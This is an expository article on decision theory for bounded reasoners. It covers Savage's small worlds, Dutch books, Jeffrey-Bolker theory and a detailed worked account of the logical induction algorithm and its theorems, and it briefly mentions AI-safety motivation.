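# Bounded reasoners in agent foundations: small worlds, logical induction and embedded agency

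## The ideal Bayesian and Savage's small worlds

Decision theory is the study of how a reasoner should choose when it does not know what will happen. Its standard model is the ideal Bayesian, a reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability exactly, who revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and who picks the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the reasoner wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

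No actual reasoner fits the model, because it would have to represent every way the world could be and know every logical consequence of its beliefs. People, companies and computer programs are small parts of the world with limited time to think. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, look for a mathematical account of how such bounded reasoners ought to believe and choose. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) noticed both problems before the field existed, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, credited that book with making Bayesian decision theory respectable.

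### An omelette with a doubtful egg

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that must be used in the omelette or wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unbroken. The world has two states, since the sixth egg is either good or rotten, and Savage defined an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. The whole problem therefore fits in the table below, which gives Savage's consequences with illustrative utilities added in brackets.

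| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (5.5) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (4.5) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (4.5) | five-egg omelette (5) |

Suppose the cook puts the chance of rot at 8%. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has an expected value of 0.92 × 6 + 0.08 × 0 = 5.52, compared with 5.42 for the saucer and 4.54 for throwing the egg away, so the cook uses the bowl. The bowl and the saucer tie at a 10% chance of rot. Above that, the saucer is better than the bowl because avoiding the risk of a ruined omelet is worth the extra washing-up.

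Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. He laid down seven postulates about these preferences and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility. One postulate forbids circular preferences. Another comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican were going to win the election, and would also buy it if the Democrat were, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage's main use for the postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

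Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already defended the laws of probability with arguments about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together lose money whatever happens. A cook who thinks the egg 8% likely to be rotten and 95% likely to be good will pay 8 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is rotten, and 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is good. The two tickets cost $1.03 and together return exactly one dollar, so the cook loses 3 cents either way. Only someone whose probabilities obey the laws is safe from every Dutch book.

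### A guest for breakfast

In the table, losing the omelette has a value of 0. Suppose the value actually depends on whether a guest is coming, which has a 50% chance. If one is, the loss is a small disaster, worth -3. If nobody is coming, the cook is content with toast and the loss is worth +3. The guest changes nothing else in the table.

If the guest and the rot are independent, the loss still averages 0 and the bowl is still the best choice. But perhaps hot weather both spoils eggs and brings the neighbours round, so that a guest is 90% likely given a rotten egg. Then losing the omelette, which can happen only if the egg is rotten, is worth an average of 0.9 × (-3) + 0.1 × 3 = -2.4. The bowl falls to 5.33 and the saucer, still at 5.42, becomes the best choice. The probabilities of a rotten egg and of a guest are each the same as before. The simple table gave the wrong answer because it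 left out the connection between them.

Savage calls a simplified description like the two-column table a small world. The grand world is the complete description, in which every state settles everything the decider cares about. We get a small world from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states, without removing any states. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of a world that contains only that egg. In the world of the dozen eggs it came from, the same sentence covers 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven.

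In the grand world a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live. Savage summed up this ideal in the proverb "Look before you leap", meaning that one should consider how every policy for the rest of one's life would turn out in every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this demand "utterly ridiculous" when carried that far, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He took the opposing proverb, "Cross that bridge when you come to it", as advice to confine a decision to a world small enough for looking before leaping to be possible. He had no general rule for choosing such a world and suspected that none exists, which leaves the choice to judgement and experience.

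### When is a small world good enough?

Savage did work out what a successful choice of small world would have to achieve. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. On the simplest analysis, Jones chooses among three sure enjoyments. But the convertible is worth its fragility only if he gets the holiday he hopes for somewhere warm and scenic. Illness in the family would make any car a mistake, and inflation would make almost any durable purchase a good idea. Having the convertible, which counts as a consequence in the small world, is therefore an act in the grand world, with results that are still uncertain.

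Savage's test follows from this. Take any two small-world consequences f and g, and any small-world event B with positive probability. The small world is adequate if the expected difference in value between f and g is the same whether or not one is told that B has happened:

E(f - g | B) = E(f - g).

The omelette example passes with the independent guest but fails with the correlated one, because a six-egg omelette beats no omelette by 6 on average but by 8.4 given that the egg is rotten.

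This failure can distort the probabilities inferred from someone's bets. Suppose an observer infers the cook's beliefs from bets in which the prizes are a six-egg omelette and no omelette. Rot increases the difference in value between the prizes, so the observer estimates the cook's probability of rot as 0.08 × 8.4/6, or 11.2%. Bets between five-egg and six-egg omelettes would reveal the true 8%. Savage showed that the distortion can be much harder to detect. A small world, taken by itself, can satisfy all seven postulates and have the right utilities but still have the wrong probabilities. In his mathematical example, the states are the vertical lines of a square over which the true probability is spread evenly, and every prize is a multiple of a single prize whose value varies across the square. The decider's bets are consistent, but they track the value of the prize instead of the chance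 of winning it.

Lotteries explain why Savage thought there was only a remote risk of being taken in by such a world. The numbers drawn from a drum have nothing to do with how much an ordinary person would enjoy a car, so a lottery passes the test. But he admitted that in general nobody can apply the test without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he called his failure to find a usable criterion "ground for caution".

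### The dispute over the restriction

In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds. He calls a world small if an agent can always consider the possibilities before acting, and large if some possibilities can't be considered until they arise. He reads Savage as having firmly stated the same limit.

The book supports him more on practice than on principle. Savage complained that nobody can carry out the survey that the grand world requires. But he also wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and he defined a small world as adequate if it agrees with the grand one. That standard would be strange if the theory were invalid in the grand world.

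Binmore's position looks stronger where the reasoner does not know what the states are. In *Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) calls a world large when one cannot anticipate every aspect of the situation that might matter. He borrows an example from Richard Price, who edited Bayes' essay, of a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun go down and has no idea whether it will return. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the states already listed but cannot add new ones. Ideal Bayesian learning therefore relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the reasoner gives some probability.

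The main reply is that a small-world judgement is an estimate of a grand-world one. It rests on partition invariance, which the philosopher James Joyce built into his formulation of expected utility theory. Under this property, the coarse and fine calculations agree if the value of each coarse outcome equals the weighted average of the finer outcomes inside it. In the omelette example, a cook who enters -2.4 instead of 0 for the ruined omelette can keep the two-column table and still get 5.33 for the bowl. The earlier error came from using the overall probabilities for the guest instead of the probabilities given a rotten egg, not from the coarseness of the table. This answers Binmore when the reasoner can guess the right averages reasonably well, but it is little help to a cook who has never thought of the guest.

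In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) proved that the cook's choice will match the one she would make with full awareness if two conditions hold. The first is that her utility separates into a part for what she has considered and a part for what she has not, which may combine only by adding and multiplying in a fixed way. The second is that the events she has considered are probabilistically independent of the rest. Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent", and the correlated guest breaks both. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The independent guest also breaks separability, because his arrival matters only if the omelette is lost, yet the small world still gives the right answer.

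Some philosophers now treat the construction of the small world as central. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) argues that a rational agent first constructs a small world and only then applies probabilities to it. His reason is that updating a large body of beliefs by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable, and a reasoner who must give every coherent hypothesis some probability has a very large body of beliefs. To illustrate how the first stage can go wrong, he uses Daniel Dennett's fable of a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant facts, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands of facts it will ignore. Greco concedes that the first stage is hard to formalise, so his agent, much like Savage's, still relies on judgement that the theory does not describe.

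### Jeffrey and Bolker's alternative

Savage's construction has another drawback, which the omelette example also illustrates. To derive probabilities from preferences, he needed preferences over every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could perform it. Two states and six consequences make 36 functions, of which the cook can carry out only three. One of the other 33 turns a rotten egg into a six-egg omelette and a good egg into a ruined bowl, and the cook has to rank it against the rest.

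*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, supports this objection with the more extreme example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it stays dry. The essay argues that an agent who is certain that no such act exists should not need an opinion about it. It also objects that the agent cannot assign a probability to her own acts, such as "I will break the egg into the bowl", because Savage kept acts and states in separate sets.

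The essay's preferred framework comes from Richard Jeffrey, in work of 1965, and Ethan Bolker, in work of 1967. They dropped the division into states, acts and consequences. Everything is a proposition, including propositions about what the agent will do, and the agent has preferences among propositions. The central axiom, averaging, says that a disjunction lies between its parts: someone who would rather visit one museum than another should rank "one or the other" somewhere between the two. If X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is

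[P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

For the cook, "I use the bowl" divides into "I use the bowl and the egg is good", worth 6, and "I use the bowl and the egg is rotten". The second divides again by whether the guest comes, and its average value is -2.4. Weighting the two values at 92% and 8% gives 5.33. The cook doesn't have to rank a miraculous omelette to get this result. The framework is also partition invariant, because it defines the value of a coarse proposition as the weighted average of the values of the finer ones.

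A drawback of Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is that preferences alone do not fix a unique set of probabilities. That takes an extra condition, such as utilities without an upper or lower limit. One reader of the essay also pointed out that Savage's framework can accommodate beliefs about one's own acts if "state" and "act" are defined broadly enough. The objection about impossible acts seems more serious, since Savage's proof uses those acts. Neither objection concerns the laws of probability, which Jeffrey and Bolker kept and which impose a requirement in any framework.

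### Knowing everything that follows

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true in every case where A is. Suppose B can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic. An ideal Bayesian who accepts the axioms must then be as certain of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the proof and whether or not anyone has found it. This requirement is called logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

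Savage wrote in a footnote that the person in his theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical statement that can be proved or disproved. Such a person could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand and would have no reason to study mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the input depended on a coin toss that nobody saw, only an observation will help, and Bayes' rule describes how to use it. But the program might instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and nobody has run it yet. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Thinking reduces it without any new observation, and Bayes' rule does not describe that kind of learning.

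A small world helps with a single bet. One can treat the digit as the result of a ten-way lottery, give each value 10%, and leave arithmetic out of the description. But this gives no guidance once the reasoner starts to calculate, because the calculation brings back the facts that the small world left out. Ian Hacking and others proposed relaxing the law, so that B has to be at least as probable as A only once someone has proved the implication. As Garrabrant and his co-authors note, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when a mathematician does most of the work.

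A recent case shows how far the ideal lies from good human judgement. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists widely believed it and built many other results on it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for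 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose title describes a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The hypothesis's falsehood had always followed from axioms that everyone accepted, so an ideal Bayesian would have given it probability zero from the start. Yet the experts who believed it in 2025 were not reasoning badly, and a theory of good reasoning should be able to explain why.

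Garrabrant and his co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. MIRI's agent foundations researchers studied small worlds and logical uncertainty because any real AI system is a bounded reasoner, and they wanted to understand what it would mean for such a system to reason well before anyone had to trust one.

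Under the betting argument, an expert who gave the hypothesis 90% in 2025 would have paid 90 cents for a ticket that could never pay out, and that single bet is a Dutch book. But a bookmaker would have needed an algorithm that nobody yet had to know the ticket was worthless when selling it. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the rule against exploitable beliefs but limited the exploiter's computing power.

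## How logical induction prices unproved statements

The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a limited reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. That fact could be a single digit of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker to efficient programs and require only that no such program can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. A reasoner may therefore lose a bet on one digit, or on a thousand. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, called this requirement a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

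### Prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 75% today must buy or sell its shares at 75 cents. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, in which every price is a fraction between 0 and 1.

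Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as a person filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner believes now from what it could work out later. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

New theorems come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that adds proved statements to a list day by day. The process could be a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees the list and tries to price sentences correctly long before they appear on it. The sentences can also be about programs. *Math for AI safety*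 (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that another agent will cooperate. An agent can use the price of that sentence as a degree of confidence while the search for a proof continues.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at the reasoner's prices. Each day, for each sentence it trades, it produces a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into a number of shares to buy (a negative number means selling). For example, a trader can compare a sentence S with "not not S", which must have the same truth value, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the price gap. If S costs 40 cents and "not not S" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of S for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not S" for 5. It gains a cent whether S is true or false.

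A trader is efficient if its program produces the formulas for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. This limit grows each day, but not exponentially.

### What counts as exploitation

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless, given what has been proved so far. On day 10 it holds ten shares worth $10, for which it paid $5. It gains another 50 cents every day after that, so its winnings grow without limit even though it never risked more than a few dollars.

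A general definition has to put a value on shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues do this using worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every statement on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still be impossible in ways that the deductive process has not yet exposed. For instance, the same digit of π can be both a 3 and a 7 in a plausible world until the list rules this out. The test requires only this much logic because a limited reasoner has to be able to apply it.

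A trader's plausible net worth is the value of its cash and shares in a plausible world. For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents each, sell three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents each, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Once "1+1=2" is on the list, the trader is up 53 cents in the plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 where it is false.

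A trader exploits a market if its potential losses are bounded but its potential gains are not, when its net worth is assessed on every day and in every world plausible on that day.

A trader can gain from shares that never pay out. Suppose "S or T" is provable but neither S nor T is. A trader buys ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten of T at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process proves "S or T", at least one of S and T is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A trader that could repeat this purchase forever at those prices would exploit the market.

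Bets on combinations like "S or T" also push the prices towards the ordinary laws of probability. According to the essay *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory got the same effect from explicit exchange rules. A trader could exchange a share of S and a share of "not S" for a dollar, so if the shares were priced at 50 and 45 cents, the trader could buy both, exchange them and make a riskless profit of 5 cents.

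A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

Resistance to these traders amounts to good reasoning because it forces prices to reflect patterns in which sentences turn out to be true. If an efficient program can pick out such a pattern and the prices ignore it for ever, a trader can use the program to win money without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect the pattern. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked whether this misses the most interesting part of the subject, which is how mathematicians arrive at reasoned beliefs about conjectures, often by analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replied that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making accurate leaps, then presumably some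 polynomial-time program can trade on it, and the market will have to become at least as accurate. If so, a logical inductor eventually keeps up with good mathematicians, but that doesn't answer Corfield's question about how they arrive at their beliefs.

The polynomial limit is a convenience. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that the limit is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit would give an inductor that detects fewer patterns but runs faster.

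*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tests the probabilities that small language models give, using far weaker traders than logical induction does. These traders can combine only two or three related claims. The models were close to consistent when every question had the same format, but bets that compared formats, or combined a claim with its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against such a trader cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, though half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a calibration term.

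### Why trades must change gradually

To resist traders, the reasoner has to choose prices that take the day's trades into account, but the trades depend on the prices. This circularity is especially severe for sentences about their own prices. Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so it contains a sentence that amounts to "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 60 cents a share, but if the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller keeps the 60 cents.

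Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. It profits at any price the reasoner sets. At 49 cents it buys and gains 51 cents, and at 50 cents it sells and gains 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring every trade to vary continuously with the prices, which in effect lets traders see prices only to a limited precision. A continuous version might buy one share at any price below 49 cents, sell one at any price above 51, and move steadily from buying to selling in between. At exactly 50 cents it makes no trade, so it gains nothing from the sentence being false at that price. More generally, a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it does neither.

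The idea had a forerunner in statistics. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first published in 2005) studied a forecaster who gives probabilities for yes-or-no events one at a time. Before each forecast, a gambler announces how much it would bet at every possible probability, and the bet must vary continuously with the probability. The forecaster picks a probability at which the gambler would bet nothing. If the gambler would bet on "yes" at every probability, the forecaster says 1, and if it would bet on "no" at every probability, the forecaster says 0. The gambler's capital therefore never grows, whatever happens.

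Forecasts chosen only to keep a gambler from winning can still be useful as predictions. When Vovk and colleagues ran a forecaster of this kind on 1,000 random bits, its probabilities were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from the share of 1s so far. When they followed the random bits with 1,000 zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly.

A logical inductor has a harder version of the same task because it must price many sentences at once, the bets on one sentence can depend on the prices of others, and it must keep any of infinitely many traders from exploiting it.

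### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues build their logical inductor from three procedures called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets the day's prices against a single trader. Take any list of prices for the sentences that the trader deals in. To each price, add the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)).

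Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and always turns one list of prices into another, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. If a sentence's price is unchanged, the trader is either not trading in it, buying at $1, or selling at $0. None of these can make a profit in any world.

The theorem proves that such prices exist but doesn't supply them, and they may not be fractions. MarketMaker therefore searches through finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader's order for day n can earn at most 2^-n dollars in any world. The search always ends because continuity ensures that fractions close enough to the exact solution will meet this limit. The trader can earn at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and so on, so its total gains always stay below $1.

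To resist every efficient trader, the reasoner must combine them into one trader for MarketMaker to work against. It cannot simply add their orders together, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains, leaving the combined trader with no profit while one of its members grew rich.

Budgeter deals with this by limiting each trader's possible losses to a budget of b dollars. If today's order could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, Budgeter scales the order down until it no longer can. It shuts a trader out permanently once the trader's unscaled orders would have lost the whole budget in some plausible world. A trader whose possible losses always stay below b trades exactly as before.

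TradingFirm combines the budgeted traders. A computer can list every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, stopping any program that exceeds its limit. On day n, TradingFirm takes the first n traders on the list. It uses infinitely many copies of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(-k-b), so the weights of all the copies add up to 1. A trader's copies with very large budgets all place the same order on a given day, so the combined order can be computed as a finite sum.

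Each day TradingFirm produces the combined order and MarketMaker sets prices in response. Those prices are the reasoner's probabilities. The procedure is computable but does not run in polynomial time, so the reasoner uses far more computing power than any of the traders it must prevent from exploiting it.

### An example with two traders

Suppose a new statement appears each day, and the deductive process proves it the next day. Two traders are active from the start. At a price of P dollars, trader A buys 0.8 - P shares of the day's statement and trader B buys 0.2 - P. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses one copy of each trader, with a budget of $1, instead of the infinitely many budgeted copies in TradingFirm. A has weight 1/4 and B has weight 1/8.

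The combined order is zero when

(0.8 - P)/4 + (0.2 - P)/8 = 0,

which gives P = 0.60. At that price A buys 0.2 shares and B sells 0.4. After weighting, the two orders cancel, so the firm gains nothing whether the statement is true or false. But since every statement turns out to be true, A gains 0.2 × 0.40 = $0.08 a day before weighting, and B loses 0.4 × 0.40 = $0.16. Without budgets this would go on for ever. The firm would always break even and MarketMaker would have no reason to change the price, yet A would be exploiting the market at B's expense.

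With budgets, B has lost $0.96 after six days and has $0.04 left. On the seventh day Budgeter lets B sell only as many shares as it can afford to lose on, which is 0.04/(1 - P). The orders now cancel when

(0.8 - P)/4 = 0.04/(8(1 - P)),

and the price rises to about 0.73. B would have sold about 0.53 shares at that price but sells only 0.15, and loses the last of its money.

| Day | Price | A buys | B sells | B's remaining budget once the statement is proved |
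|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | $0.84 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | $0.04 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.15 | $0 |
| 8 onwards | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

By the end, A has gained 50 cents and B has lost a dollar. Weighted by 1/4 and 1/8, the gain and the loss are both 12.5 cents, so the firm has still broken even. A has stopped winning because no trader is left to lose to it. The price stays at 0.80, although every statement is true, because neither trader will pay more. The full TradingFirm also includes traders that will pay more, and they push the price higher.

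These are the exact clearing prices. MarketMaker's search would accept any price within the day's tolerance. On the first two days it would accept any price at all, because the two traders together could not make as much as 25 cents.

### Why no efficient trader can exploit the result

Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. It appears at some position k on TradingFirm's list. TradingFirm leaves out the trader's trades before day k, which changes the trader's net worth by only a fixed amount. By the definition of exploitation, the trader's plausible net worth grows without limit, while its possible losses stay below some whole number of dollars b. Budgeter therefore never alters the trades of the copy with budget b, so that copy's plausible net worth also grows without limit.

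TradingFirm holds this copy at weight 2^(-k-b). Its other copies can lose no more than their budgets, which add up to less than $2 when multiplied by their weights. The firm's plausible net worth is therefore always at least 2^(-k-b) times the successful copy's, minus $2, so it would have to grow without limit as the copy's does. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that the firm can never make more than $1 in total. This contradiction shows that no efficient trader exploits the market.

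The argument also limits what any one trader can win. If the third trader on the list has possible losses that always stay below $5, its weight in the firm is 1/256, so from the day it joins it can never be more than $3 × 256 = $768 ahead. The limit is finite for every efficient trader, but it doubles with each place down the list.

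## What logical inductors are proved to do, and their limits

No efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk against a logical inductor, so any flaw in the prices that would allow this must eventually disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from this fact, usually by describing a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. The traders described below switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules don't allow, but the full proofs use continuous versions.

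### Where the prices end up

Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents on each swing. It would never own more than one share, so it would never risk more than 40 cents. A logical inductor cannot be exploited in this way, so the price of every sentence must converge to a limit. The proof depends on capping the trader's holding at one share. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit on every swing, but its possible losses would have no bound, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

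The limiting prices also form a coherent probability distribution. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices do this if they meet three conditions: provable sentences cost $1, refutable ones cost nothing, and if S and T cannot both be true, "S or T" costs as much as S and T together. If a proved sentence settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day for a riskless gain of 5 cents. If a refuted one settled at 5 cents, a trader could sell a share every day for the same gain. If S settled at 30 cents, T at 35 and "S or T" at 70, a trader could buy S and T for 65 cents and sell "S or T" for 70. Once the deductive process has ruled out S and T both being true, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 5 cents.

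In the limit, then, the prices obey the laws of probability exactly, and the inductor is as logically omniscient as an ideal Bayesian. These properties are easier to achieve than sensible prices before the proofs arrive. A reasoner who prices every sentence at zero, and raises the price to $1 when a proof turns up, also ends up certain of every theorem. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with a coherent limit in 2012.

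### Getting ahead of the proofs

If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price on day n for the nth theorem approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs fall further and further behind. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every whole number n, although the axioms of arithmetic don't prove this for all n at once. Running the program proves any single case, but the proof might take 1 day for the first case, 10 for the second and 100 for the third. Writing down the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" takes almost no time, so the result applies to these sentences.

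If the theorem were false, the price would fall short of a dollar by some fixed margin, say 5 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and then look for the next underpriced sentence. It might wait a thousand years between purchases, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check only some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results but had grounds to trust the next one after enough of them had turned out right.

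It may be much harder to tell which of the three numbers the program will output, but the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" must eventually total about a dollar, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. If an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, each with exactly three provable and four refutable, the prices in each group eventually total about $3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. The statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and Hacking in 1967 proposed weaker versions of the probability laws for limited reasoners. For logical inductors, a weaker version follows from the ban on exploitation.

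Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that only the first few of these digits can be computed in practice. Suppose that in the long run a tenth of the digits are 7s in any selection an efficient program makes, even if the program uses the market's prices to choose. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and make an average of 2 cents a share.

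Savage asked for this behaviour in a 1967 paper. Treating the digit as a ten-way lottery also gives 10%, but the logical inductor's price can keep changing as the calculation proceeds, and it ends at 0 or 1.

A reasoner can price every sentence correctly and still appear badly calibrated. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit for each block decides whether all its sentences are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, yet partway through the tenth block, the reasoner may have given that price to hundreds of millions of consecutive sentences that were all true. The calibration theorem is therefore conditional. If the share of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%.

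### Prices for sentences about prices

Some sentences are about the prices themselves, so the reasoner also has beliefs about its own beliefs, and these become accurate too. As n grows, the day-n price of "S costs more than 70 cents on day n" approaches $1 if S costs clearly more than that on day n, and $0 if it costs clearly less.

The earlier self-referential sentence has a version for each day n: "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents". Buyers would profit if the prices stayed clearly below 80 cents, and sellers if they stayed clearly above. The prices therefore approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. A person would be in the same position if a friend with a precise brain scanner asked, "Will you give this claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow morning?" Becoming confident that the answer is yes would raise the person's probability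 above 80%, which would make the answer no.

A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(X given that P_later(X) is above p) is at least about p.

If X costs 30 cents today, the reasoner can still give X a probability of at least 95% on the supposition that its price will later exceed 95 cents. If it gave less, a trader could profit by buying a bet on X today that is called off unless the later price exceeds 95 cents, then selling the bet at that later price. So the reasoner expects its future self to change its mind only for good reasons.

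Taken literally, the formula fails for some self-referential sentences. Let X be the sentence "the later price of X will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, X is false, so the reasoner should not give X 50% when supposing this. The exact theorem avoids the problem by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. The later price of X will be so close to 50 cents that this weight is almost zero, so the theorem requires almost nothing. The reasoner gives X about 50% if told only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, but considers X almost certainly false if told that the price will be exactly 50 cents.

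### Trusting arithmetic without being certain of it

Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can still assign high prices to limited statements of that consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads from the axioms to a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases. Each of these sentences has a proof, since one could in principle check every string of that length, so this is another case of theorems getting high prices before their proofs are found.

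A reasoner who trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would pass this test too. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists such theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent approaches zero, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found.

The axioms neither prove nor refute the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent." If its price approached zero, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total on an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. The price therefore has to settle above zero, and a similar argument with a trader that sells shows that it has to settle below $1.

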